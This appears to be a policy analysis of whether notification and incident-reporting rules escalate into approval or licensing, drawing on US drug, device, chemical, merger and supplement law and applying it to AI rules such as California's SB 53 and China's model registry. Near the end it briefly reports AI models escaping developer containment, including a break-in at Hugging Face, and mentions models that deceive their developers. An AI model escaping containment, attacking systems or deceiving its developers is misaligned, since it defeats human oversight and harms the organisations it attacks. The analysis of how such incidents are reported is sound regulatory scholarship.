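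A company that notifies the FDA voluntarily can ask the agency to stop evaluating, for example when officials raise doubts, and can legally keep selling if its own judgement of safety is correct. Before 1962, by contrast, a company that withdrew its application for a drug could not sell it.

This system stayed in place after several scandals. In 2010 the FDA warned makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks that the caffeine was an unapproved additive, after students fell seriously ill. In 2022 a lentil dish sickened hundreds of people and put more than 130 in hospital. It contained flour made from the seeds of the South American tara tree, an ingredient the FDA had not known about in advance.

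A proposed FDA rule would make the notice compulsory. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the agency to look for a way to end secret safety judgements, and it published the proposal on 11 August 2026. A company would have to file before selling a new ingredient, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). For ingredients already on the market, a short submission would be enough. The FDA's review of a full notice could last up to 405 days, including the initial check and both possible extensions, but the company could sell the ingredient throughout. Sherman (2026) reports in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* that FDA officials repeated in October that the exemption from approval would remain.

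The proposal is therefore not an escalation in the sense used here, since a company would not have to wait for an answer. It could still give officials more leverage, because a company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer have met the duty to notify. Failure to notify would not by itself make the food illegal, but the FDA says it would weigh that failure when choosing which products to investigate. A cautious company might then prefer to wait for the agency's letter. If the rule takes effect, the key measure will be how many companies do.

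The FDA may lack the authority even to require notices. In 2016 it said it had no express power to do so, and it now relies on implied powers (Beveridge & Diamond, *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, 2026). The agency also accepts that current law does not let it require approval. The exemption has lasted partly because only Congress can remove it, and bills to require notices have so far failed. Kennedy has asked Congress for further powers, so the outcome could still change. The public can comment on the proposal until 9 December 2026, and mandatory filing would begin about 20 months after the FDA published a final rule.

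### Mergers

In 1976, Congress created large notice systems for medical devices, chemicals and mergers. Companies could proceed if the government didn't respond in time. They have since lost that right for devices and chemicals but still have it for mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large deal notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait thirty days. Previously, companies often completed mergers before officials had time to examine them, and courts were reluctant to break up a merged company.

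Officials who want to know more can issue a "second request" for documents within the thirty days. The deal then has to wait until both parties have substantially complied, plus another thirty days in most cases. After that the parties can close unless the agency acts. The agency can't refuse permission itself, so it has to persuade a court to block a deal against the parties' will.

For most deals, this is notice in practice as well as in law. In fiscal year 2025, officials could have issued a second request on 1,944 transactions and did so on 41, or 2.1 per cent, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. They opened an initial investigation into fewer than one in ten. The two agencies took enforcement action in 18 cases that year, including two over deals that the parties had not reported under the Act. Five cases began as lawsuits and five as settlements.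 In the other eight, the parties abandoned four deals and restructured four after officials raised concerns.

The few deals that worry officials face something closer to approval. A second request can take many months to answer, and companies often agree to wait longer than the Act requires. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many deals companies abandon this way. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found that the agencies' formal statements covered only a fraction of the second-request investigations that closed in 2025. But it still matters that officials must go to court to block a deal. After the FTC sued in August 2025, a court injunction stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a maker of heart valves. The FTC lost its case against the purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, though the buyer still sold part of its existing coatings business because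 of the lawsuit.

Officials have at times slowed the procedure without changing the default. Companies can ask them to end the thirty-day waiting period early, and officials granted 861 of 1,133 such requests in fiscal 2020 but 5 of 1,345 in fiscal 2022. Officials introduced a longer notification form in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, so companies can use the old form while the FTC appeals.

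Facebook's purchase of Instagram is the best-known test of the system. The FTC examined the deal in 2012 and let it close, then sued in 2020 to undo it and lost in November 2025. In the meantime, some members of Congress proposed making companies prove that their very large acquisitions were harmless, but the proposal did not pass. A bad merger raises prices or weakens competition, so it is harder to point to a victim than it was for Congress after a poisoning. Judges have also long decided which mergers are legal, and officials can already slow the deals they care about most. A general approval rule would make officials decide on some 2,000 deals a year, nearly all of which they now leave alone.

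### Gene research and engineered crops

Scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and some feared that this might create new diseases. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that banned some experiments and required prior review and special containment for others. The guidelines were a condition of federal funding, so they did not bind companies that used their own money.

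Several bills in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have gone further, and some would have licensed laboratories. Congress passed none of them, and NIH began relaxing its own rules at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, most routine experiments were exempt or could begin as soon as the researcher notified a local safety committee. Riskier work, such as putting altered genes into people, still needed prior review.

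Much of this relaxation was a response to evidence. Researchers had done a great deal of the work without any known case of illness, and tests of the danger found it lower than many had feared. Relaxation was also easier because NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress and its scientific advisers wanted to do the experiments. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with altered genes without the required permission. NIH withdrew some of his funding but kept loosening the rules for laboratory work.

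The Department of Agriculture also replaced permits with notices for many outdoor trials of engineered crops. From 1987, anyone planting such a crop outdoors generally needed a permit. In 1993 the department let developers of six familiar crops, including maize, cotton and soybeans, submit a simpler notice instead if the trial met certain safety conditions, and in 1997 it extended this option to most other plants. The notice still resembled a quick approval, because officials were supposed to acknowledge a suitable notice within thirty days, and a developer whose notice they rejected had to apply for a permit.

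Two failures tested the arrangement more directly than ephedra had tested the supplement law. In 2006, traces of an experimental rice, last grown in trials in 2001, turned up in the American rice supply. Foreign buyers restricted imports, and Bayer, which owned the experimental rice, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. In 2013, a farmer in Oregon found unapproved engineered wheat, years after its field trials had ended. Neither case caused any known illness, and the losses fell mainly on farmers and exporters.

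Before 2020, the US Department of Agriculture replaced notice with permits only for certain plants. In 2003 it again required permits for crops engineered to make industrial chemicals, after a company making a pig vaccine in maize had contaminated soybeans in Nebraska. It added engineered wheat in 2016. In 2020 it abolished the notice procedure but also exempted many engineered plants from regulation, so the same reform tightened the rules for some plants and relaxed them for others. A federal court struck down that reform in December 2024, which restored the older regulations, including the notice procedure.

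## Does incident reporting lead to approval rules?

A legislature can turn a duty to notify before sale into an approval rule by no longer treating officials' silence as permission, as Congress did for drugs in 1962 and for chemicals in 2016. Incident reporting can't be converted this way, because the product is already in use when the report arrives. If reporting leads to approval, it must do so indirectly, by supplying evidence that persuades a legislature or regulator to require permission. But legislators might also choose reporting because they don't want approval or can't get the votes for it, in which case a reporting law would be a sign that approval is unlikely.

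The dates give a first test.

| Product | Incident reporting | Permission before sale | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, United States | 1962, for makers of approved new drugs | Approval, 1962 | Together |
| Drugs, Britain | 1964, the voluntary Yellow Card scheme for doctors | Licences, from 1971 | Reporting first |
| Medical devices, United States | 1984 for manufacturers, 1990 for hospitals | Approval for the riskiest, 1976; clearance order for others on the notice route, 1990 | Between the two |
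| Industrial chemicals, United States | 1976, for information suggesting a substantial risk | Required decision on new chemicals, 2016 | Reporting first |
| Dietary supplements, United States | 2006 | None | No approval after 20 years |
| Cosmetics, United States | 2022 | None, except for colour additives | No approval so far |
| Automated vehicles, United States | 2021, relaxed in 2025 | No general federal approval; some states require permits | No federal approval so far |

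Stricter rules followed incident reporting in three cases, but the reports were not the main cause in any of them. Britain set up its drug committee because of thalidomide, before any doctor had reported a side effect on a Yellow Card. The FDA asked for the 1990 clearance rule to protect its interpretation of "equivalent". The chemical reform came 40 years after the reporting duty, and it happened largely because companies wanted relief from state laws.

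### When reports did lead to approval

Surgical mesh for vaginal prolapse is the clearest case of incident reports contributing to a stricter rule. In 2008 the FDA warned doctors that manufacturers had sent it more than 1,000 reports of complications from mesh over three years, but it called such complications rare. Over the next three years it received another 2,874 reports, 1,503 of them about prolapse repair. In 2011 it said that serious complications were not rare, and asked its advisers whether the product belonged in the strictest regulatory class. In 2016 it began requiring full approval for the product instead of clearance. In 2019 it ordered the last manufacturers to stop selling mesh for this use because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

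The other 1,371 reports were about mesh used to treat incontinence, and the FDA left most of those products on the clearance route. Similar numbers of reports drew officials' attention to both products, but the FDA's decisions depended largely on clinical studies. Trials suggested that the usual incontinence operation worked well, while the FDA's review of the research found no good evidence that mesh placed through the vagina treated prolapse better than ordinary surgery.

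The FDA could act on these reports without a new statute, because an approval procedure for devices already existed and officials only had to move one type of product into it. Similarly, in Britain, Yellow Card reports of blood clots helped persuade the drug committee in 1969 to advise doctors against high-oestrogen contraceptive pills. It is much harder for reports to create an approval procedure where none exists.

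### Reporting in place of approval

Dietary supplements are the best evidence that legislators use incident reporting as a substitute for approval rules. Metabolife, a leading seller of ephedra, logged customers' calls about ill effects but gave the records to the FDA only in 2002, after the Justice Department had begun a criminal investigation. GAO later counted 14,684 calls that mentioned at least one health problem. In 2003 Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill that would have required companies both to report serious harm and to prove that supplements containing stimulants were safe before selling them, but it failed. In 2006 Durbin and Orrin Hatch, a chief author of the permissive 1994 supplement law, sponsored a bill that kept the reporting duty without the approval requirement. Much of the industry supported it, and it became law that December.

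Companies must now send the FDA any report of a serious reaction within 15 business days. After twenty years of these reports, Congress still does not require approval.

Cosmetics followed much the same course. By the summer of 2016 the FDA had received 127 complaints about WEN, a hair conditioner that users blamed for hair loss and rashes. Inspectors then learned that the companies behind it had received more than 21,000. A 2022 law required cosmetics companies to report serious reactions, including significant hair loss, and let the FDA order recalls. Congress left out an earlier bill's requirement that the agency review at least five ingredients a year. The complaints contributed to a stricter law, but not to an approval rule. Cosmetics are weaker evidence than supplements that reporting takes the place of approval, because approval of every cosmetic was never a serious option.

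California's SB 53 fits both explanations. It kept the incident reporting from the bill vetoed in 2024 but dropped the yearly outside audits and the kill switch requirement, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But the legislature also meant the reports to inform later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to avoid choosing between acting early, which could entrench bad policy, and waiting, which could leave people exposed to serious risks. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year, according to the governor's 2025 signing announcement.

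Legislators can pass a reporting law instead of an approval requirement, and the reports can later serve as evidence for requiring approval. The historical evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

### Why most incidents go unreported

Reports can justify a stricter rule only if they reach officials, and most do not. GAO asked a representative sample of American community hospitals about problems they had in 1984 with ten types of medical device, and published the results in December 1986. About 99 per cent of the problems had never reached the FDA. Of these problems, 9 per cent had injured someone and 37 per cent could have caused serious injury or death.

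In the survey, hospitals reported only half of the problems to anyone outside, and less than half of those in which a patient was hurt. Most of these reports went to the manufacturer or distributor, often because the device was under warranty or a service contract, and 83 per cent of them were oral. Staff were more likely to report a design flaw than a mistake in using the device. Slightly more than half of the professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system.

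The survey covered 1984, nearly all of which came before the FDA's reporting rule for manufacturers took effect that December, so it measured the problem the rule was meant to solve. GAO expected the rule to help only slightly, because manufacturers could not pass on what hospitals had not told them. Its later work supported that forecast. GAO (1989) found that in any given year since 1985, only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report had done so, although it could not tell how many of the rest had broken the rule. Almost half of the recalls in the most serious category had no incident report, according to GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases*.

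Some manufacturers knew of problems with their devices but did not report them all. GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor* describes a company that made home monitors for people who stop breathing in their sleep. Between 1983 and 1989, the company received at least 70 complaints linking its monitor to deaths. It kept records of complaints but did not fully comply with the reporting rule. FDA staff inspected the company eight times from 1984 to 1989 but did not identify the under-reporting until the rule had been in force for four years.

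Congress responded to these gaps by requiring more reporting. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*, it extended the duty to hospitals in 1990 because they had rarely reported voluntarily. In this instance, the approval rules for the riskiest devices did not change.

Chemical companies withheld information too. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had failed to tell the EPA what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. This included evidence from 1981 that the chemical could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby.

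### More reports, or more harm?

Because so many incidents go unreported, a change in reporting can easily affect the number of reports more than a change in safety does. GAO found that device manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four. Hospitals were using more devices by then, and Congress had tightened the rules around the same time, so the increase doesn't show that devices had become four times as dangerous. The FDA also received 948 reports about supplements in the first ten months of 2008, when the new reporting duty was in force, up from 298 in the same months of 2007.

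An amnesty can produce an even sharper rise in reports. In the 1990s the EPA offered chemical companies limited penalties if they searched their files for risk information they should already have submitted. The companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports, many of them years old. A chart of reports by filing date would make old hazards look like a wave of new ones.

Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. In June 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published its first figures on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes. Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road, and the cars sent the company crash data automatically, whereas some competitors learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Without mileage data and a common way of detecting crashes, the figures could not show whose system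 was safer.

The number of reported crashes can also fall because the reporting rules change. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of some driver-assistance crashes in which the car had to be towed but nobody was badly hurt. Any drop in reported crashes after that date is partly a result of this change.

More reports do not guarantee a better response either. Despite the fourfold increase in reports, GAO concluded in 1997 that the medical device reporting system gave no early warning, because the FDA did not systematically ensure that anyone dealt with the reported problems.

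### What the AI counts can show

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published an official count of frontier AI incidents yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries starting 1 January 2027, and the state's register entry for them, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates but no filed report. The article of the EU AI Act that requires developers to report serious incidents does not require the AI Office to publish totals.

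California's first count of incident reports could well be zero, which would be very weak evidence about safety. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developers, which also requires signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) in effect call this requirement circular, because officials often need the report to find out whether the risk has grown. They think the break-in arguably met parts of the definition but doubt that it met all of them.

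A count of zero reports could also mean that developers aren't complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders will find it hard to check, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the yearly summary will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, so lawmakers could learn more than the public does. But a confidential report is less likely to cause the kind of public alarm that helped pass the drug law of 1962.

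The public learns about AI incidents mostly from companies that choose to disclose them, or from the victims. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that the others might have had such failures without disclosing them. Meta disclosed an incident later. Ranking companies by these disclosures would make the most candid ones look the most dangerous. Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's permission. It covered 18 days, and the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

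Unofficial tallies have the opposite problem, because they count too many kinds of event. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had about 1,825 entries by November 2026. One of the latest was about a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. The crash is worth recording, but a total that counts it alongside a cyberattack by escaped agents has no clear meaning.

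AI developers can also know more about their products' failures than the device makers of the 1980s did. A pacemaker company depended on hospitals to tell it about a failure. When a model misbehaves inside the developer's own systems, the developer holds the logs and may be the only party that can recognise the incident, so its position is closer to that of Metabolife, which had its own call records. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered by a company's own risk assessment can give the company a reason to assess less. When a customer's use of a model causes harm, though, the developer may know as little as the pacemaker company did.

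SB 53's reports have so far played no visible part in the proposals to strengthen it. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August, after disclosing its own incident, it asked California to make the law stricter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). None of the escapes that companies had disclosed by then had triggered the law's reporting duty. In November the Governor of California cited "dozens of recent incidents" to support the state's new safety recommendations, which would also widen incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on the recommendations in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). If the legislature widens the definition of a reportable incident in 2027, later summaries will probably show more incidents than the first, even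 if the models behave no worse.

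## What triggers escalation, and how common is it?

Incident reports did little to turn notice rules into approval requirements, so something else must explain why Congress ended some notice rules and kept others. The table compares eight American laws that required companies to notify the federal government but let them proceed unless officials acted. It leaves out three similar arrangements that fit this description poorly. Companies can sell ingredients "generally recognised as safe" without notifying anyone, gene researchers mostly notify a local committee, and the notice rule for engineered crops required officials to answer.

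| Regime | Notice law | Escalation | Years | Disaster or scandal | Bill already drafted | Industry position | Informal practice beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1938 | 1962 | 24 | Thalidomide, mostly abroad | Yes | Against its patent and price rules | Strong: officials restarted the clock |
| Pesticides | 1947 | 1964 | 17 | No single disaster; *Silent Spring* | Unclear | Unclear | Weak: officials could only warn |
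| Devices | 1976 | 1990 | 14 | Heart-valve fractures | Yes, the FDA had asked for the change | Comfortable with the old default | Strong: officials treated notices as applications |
| Industrial chemicals | 1976 | 2016 | 40 | Elk River spill | Yes | In favour, as part of a bargain | Moderate: companies agreed to suspend reviews |
| Clinical trials | 1962 | None | 64 so far | Deaths in 1993 and 1999 | No prominent bill | Unclear | Strong: officials settle problems before a hold |
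| Mergers | 1976 | None | 50 so far | Facebook's purchase of Instagram | Yes, for very large deals; it failed | Unclear | Strong, but only for the few deals officials question |
| Dietary supplements | 1994 | None | 32 so far | Ephedra deaths | Yes, for stimulants; it failed | For reporting, not approval | Weak: an FDA letter does not stop a sale |
| Food-contact materials | 1997 | None | 29 so far | PFAS in packaging | No prominent bill | Unclear | Moderate: the FDA persuaded makers to stop selling PFAS |

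### Disasters and bills waiting for one

None of the four escalations followed the commonly expected path, in which a company notifies the regulator, officials do nothing, the product hurts people, and the legislature decides that officials should have had to give an answer. The notice procedure had kept thalidomide off the market, the heart valve had gone through full approval, the Elk River chemical had never needed a notice, and DDT had not needed the protest procedure. Officials did know in advance about the drug trials that killed patients and about the PFAS in packaging, but those notice rules stayed in place.

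A looser version of the theory, in which any public alarm can trigger escalation, fits better. Senator Kefauver's drug bill was failing until thalidomide became news. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, many public figures expressed outrage when they learned that Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets while its application was pending, and that about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, had received them. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, according to the FDA. Despite the alarm, Congress had first deleted most of Kefauver's pricing amendments.

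The looser version is hard to refute because it defines a crisis so broadly that a historian can find one before almost any law. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises. They note how much these crises vary, with examples ranging from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* to the gas leak at Bhopal.

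Alarm combined with a drafted bill is a more precise condition, and drugs, devices and chemicals all met it. But it is not sufficient for escalation, because supplements also met it and Congress passed only the reporting half of Senator Durbin's bill.

Bills to license AI development have already been proposed. One of them, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would create a new federal department to issue permits for work on advanced AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Because the department would be new, the bill does not depend on the offices that receive AI notices in California and New York.

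### Officials who stretch the rules

Officials can escalate a notice rule themselves, by restarting deadlines or requesting data until a company in effect needs their consent. The legislature then only has to write existing practice into law. The 1990 device law fits this account well, since the FDA feared that a court would reject its broad reading of "equivalent" and asked Congress to protect that reading. The drug law fits less well because, although Congress kept the grounds for refusal that reviewers were already using, the campaign for the law was about prices and effectiveness, and the legal basis of the reviewers' letters was not an issue.

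Informal control was just as strong over clinical trials, where the law did not change. The difference may be that the FDA's power to hold a trial was legally secure, while its reading of "equivalent" was not. If so, officials who control AI releases through powers that a court might take away have the strongest motive to seek a licensing law. But this explanation rests on one clear case.

### Companies that prefer a gate

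Approval requirements can protect established firms from newcomers. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that big firms can pay for lawyers and compliance teams and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, also expects compulsory vetting to harm competition. If established firms agree, they are likely to lobby for such requirements.

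The table offers little support for this. Device manufacturers had become comfortable with selling automatically after ninety days, according to MD+DI. Supplement makers backed a reporting duty. Chemical companies supported a required decision, but they got limits on state laws in return. Public positions are imperfect evidence, because a company may privately welcome what its trade association opposes. Still, this record suggests that companies rarely ask for approval requirements and accept them in exchange for something else.

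A draft Senate bill offers a similar trade in AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. OpenAI's 2023 call for licences is better evidence that a leading firm may want licensing even without such a trade, although Congress did not act on it.

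### Registries that make control cheaper

The law professor Eugene Volokh worked out how a modest law can lead to a stricter one. In his definition, a slippery slope exists when adopting law A makes it materially more likely that other people will adopt law B. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, stresses that it doesn't matter whether one can draw a sensible line between the two laws. What matters is whether later voters, judges and legislators will draw it there. His example is gun registration leading to confiscation, which could happen in six ways:

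- registration makes owning a gun look like a privilege that the government grants;
- each step is so small that busy people ignore it;
- the first victory gives supporters of gun control political momentum;
- registration discourages ownership, so fewer voters have a reason to oppose confiscation;
- the register shows officials where the guns are, which makes confiscation cheaper;
- the register gives police legal grounds for searches that would otherwise be unconstitutional.

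Volokh found only the last two fairly plausible for guns. The argument about cost also carries over most easily to notice laws, and it holds even if nobody changes their mind about licensing.

Suppose a legislature of 100 members is considering a rule for AI models. Twenty-five members want no rule, 20 want to require notice but not approval, and 55 want to require approval. However, 15 of the 55 object to paying for a new office of any kind. A bill for approval gets 40 votes and fails. A bill for notice passes with 60 votes, from those 40 and the 20 who want only notice. Five years later, the state has an office with forms and trained staff. Approval no longer requires a new office, so the 15 support it and it passes with 55 votes. The 20 members who wanted only notice made this possible, and they might have voted against notice if they had foreseen it. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope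 inefficiency" for the way a useful first step can fail because people fear the second.

The chemical law is the best historical match, because Congress could build on the EPA's existing forms, reviewers and files. But the agencies that handle mergers, supplements and packaging have had decades to build up the same resources, and approval requirements have not followed. One reason may be that setting up an office costs less than the much longer reviews that approval requires. A notice law pays only for the office, so some of the 15 members might keep objecting.

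Volokh also accepted that slippery-slope arguments have limits. Societies create police forces even though they could in theory lead to a police state, because the risk is worth taking.

### Crisis powers and reputation

Two other theories better explain why approval requirements last than why they begin. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that national crises wore down the barriers to a larger American government. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, federal power grew in both world wars and the Great Depression, then shrank after each, but never to its earlier level. Higgs called this a ratchet effect.

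All four approval rules in the table are still in force, the oldest after 64 years. The 1997 device exemptions were a partial retreat, which Higgs's theory allows. Packaging is harder to reconcile with the theory because Congress returned from approval to notice in most cases, though that approval rule was not originally a crisis measure. None of the eight regimes is a direct test of the theory, since none escalated through an emergency order that officials then kept. The export controls that the American government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are closer to a direct test.

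Carpenter's history of the FDA suggests a different source of power, the agency's reputation as a protector of the public. This fits drugs, where Kelsey became a national heroine weeks before the vote. It does not fit devices or chemicals, because Congress gave the FDA and the EPA more power after years of criticism that they were failing. The FDA's reputation did not win it approval power over supplements either. Reputation probably matters more for how far officials can stretch the powers they have than for whether they gain new ones. Carpenter (2024) also lists reasons why drug-style approval might suit frontier AI badly, including that the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain.

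### Backlogs, courts and competition

Officials who must approve products have to decide every application, and they often can't keep up. A backlog usually leads to exemptions for low-risk products, as it did for medical devices. In packaging, slow decisions helped persuade Congress to replace most approvals with notice. Approval requirements can also be put off for decades. A 1960 law gave makers of colour additives two and a half years to win approval for products already on sale, but let the FDA extend the deadline without limit. Some of those additives were still on the market without approval half a century later, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010).

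The effect of courts is less predictable. They can block informal escalation, as they did when they stopped the FDA from treating supplement ingredients as food additives and from regulating laboratory tests as devices. But an agency's fear of losing in court can also lead to formal escalation, as the FDA's did in 1990.

AI developers may have a constitutional defence that drug companies lacked. *Out of Control* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. No court has settled the question for AI models. If courts did protect developers this way, notice laws might become easier to pass because, as Volokh pointed out, a constitutional right can reassure people who like a modest rule but fear it could lead to a ban.

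Competition makes delay unusually expensive for AI developers. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, explains that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. A drug company that waits a year still has years of patent protection left, but an AI developer may have lost most of its advantage. AI developers therefore have a stronger reason than drug companies to fight a rule that makes them wait for an answer.

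### The slippery-slope argument about AI

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes the argument most directly. In May 2026 the White House was considering reviewing AI models before release. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". An administration might first ask for proof that a model won't help build cyber weapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) similarly argues that once release requires permission, technical decisions inevitably become political.

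President Trump's order of 2 June made the review voluntary and ruled out licensing. That day Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), warned that the review could still become "a de facto gatekeeping regime". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) predicts a similar shift but supports it, describing the order as scaffolding for a workable mandatory system.

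Others thought licensing had already arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, called the order "de facto mandatory" licensing as soon as it appeared. By the end of the summer, the libertarian Cato Institute was calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the centre-left Center for American Progress, had reached the same conclusion. It argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. By contrast, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, written before the export controls, saw little appetite for regulation in the order.

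These writers are mostly worried about government testing before release, a much bigger step than a duty to file a report. Loesel even recommends voluntary testing by the Commerce Department. Ball thinks the June order created licensing but still wants Congress to turn the state disclosure laws into federal law, so people who fear licensing don't necessarily fear notification duties.

The federal history also fits poorly with the argument that notification leads to licensing. President Biden had required developers to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump rescinded that order within hours of taking office. Loesel points out that sixteen months later, with the notice duty gone, the same administration was planning something arguably more intrusive. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that some in the industry, including the investor Marc Andreessen, blamed the plans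 on people who had warned about AI risks. He replies that AI progress itself drove the government's response. If so, concern about powerful models may lead to both notice and licensing, without one causing the other.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that policymakers' early decisions can create lasting "path dependencies". These could push a notice law towards licensing, but they could equally keep the law as it is once officials and companies have organised their work around it.

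Loesel's main precedent is China's algorithm registry. From March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion had to file basic information within ten working days of launching. The 2023 rules for generative AI left the filing procedure unchanged on paper. In practice, officials began accepting filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe, according to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study by Matt Sheehan.

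Experts disagree about whether China's filing system for generative AI amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang described it as registration. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process and found support for both views. The original filing is still largely a formality, but public chatbots must also go through a second procedure, in which officials test the model before launch, sometimes over several rounds. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Bit Wise notes that the government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how often it blocks one.

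For public chatbots, the evidence favours Sheehan, so the registry did escalate informally, and quickly. It is weaker evidence of a general tendency, because it is only one case of a registry becoming something like a licence. China also registers construction projects, books and even the colour of cars, and the Carnegie Endowment explains that these systems are explicitly not licences.

### How often notice has escalated

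Across the eight notice laws, the escalation rate is roughly 1.5 per cent a year, or four escalations in 270 regime-years, where a regime-year is one law in force for one year. The four laws that escalated lasted 24, 17, 14 and 40 years before they did, a total of 95. The four that survive have lasted 64, 50, 32 and 29 years, a total of 175.

If the risk is the same every year, a notice law has a 1.5 per cent chance of escalating in any one year. Its chance of escalating is then about 14 per cent within ten years (1 − 0.985^10) and about 31 per cent within twenty-five years.

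The result depends heavily on which cases are included. Two that could be added are Europe's notice rule for chemicals, which has kept its default for 45 years, and the American notice rule for crop trials, which lasted 27 years, until 2020. But the Department of Agriculture began requiring permits again for some of those crops in 2003, which could fairly be called an escalation after ten years.

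| Cases counted | Escalations | Regime-years | Rate per year | Chance over 10 years | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight American laws | 4 | 270 | 1.5% | 14% | 31% |
| Without devices and pesticides | 2 | 239 | 0.8% | 8% | 19% |
| With European chemicals and crop trials as survivors | 4 | 342 | 1.2% | 11% | 25% |
| With China's registry as an escalation after one year | 5 | 271 | 1.8% | 17% | 37% |
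| With China's registry, and crop trials as an escalation in 2003 | 6 | 281 | 2.1% | 19% | 42% |

Adding or dropping two cases can therefore move the twenty-five-year figure from 31 per cent to as low as 19 or as high as 42. Chance adds more uncertainty, because even if the eight laws were a random sample, four escalations would be consistent with a true twenty-five-year risk of about 10 to 60 per cent.

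The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. None of the eight laws escalated in its first ten years, but three escalated within twenty-five. The formula may therefore overstate the risk that a young law such as SB 53 will escalate soon, although China's registry shows that informal escalation can happen much faster. The rate may also have fallen. Three of the four escalations happened by 1990, in 111 regime-years, and only one in the 159 regime-years since. With so few events, that difference could easily be due to chance.

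No calculation can correct the bias in a hand-picked sample. Lists of landmark statutes such as *History of Federal Regulation* have the same bias, because nobody compiles such a list for duties that never changed. Adding thirty hypothetical notice laws that each lasted thirty years without escalating would lower the twenty-five-year risk of escalation from 31 to 8 per cent. Adding instead ten hypothetical forgotten laws that each became approval requirements after five years would raise it to 67 per cent.

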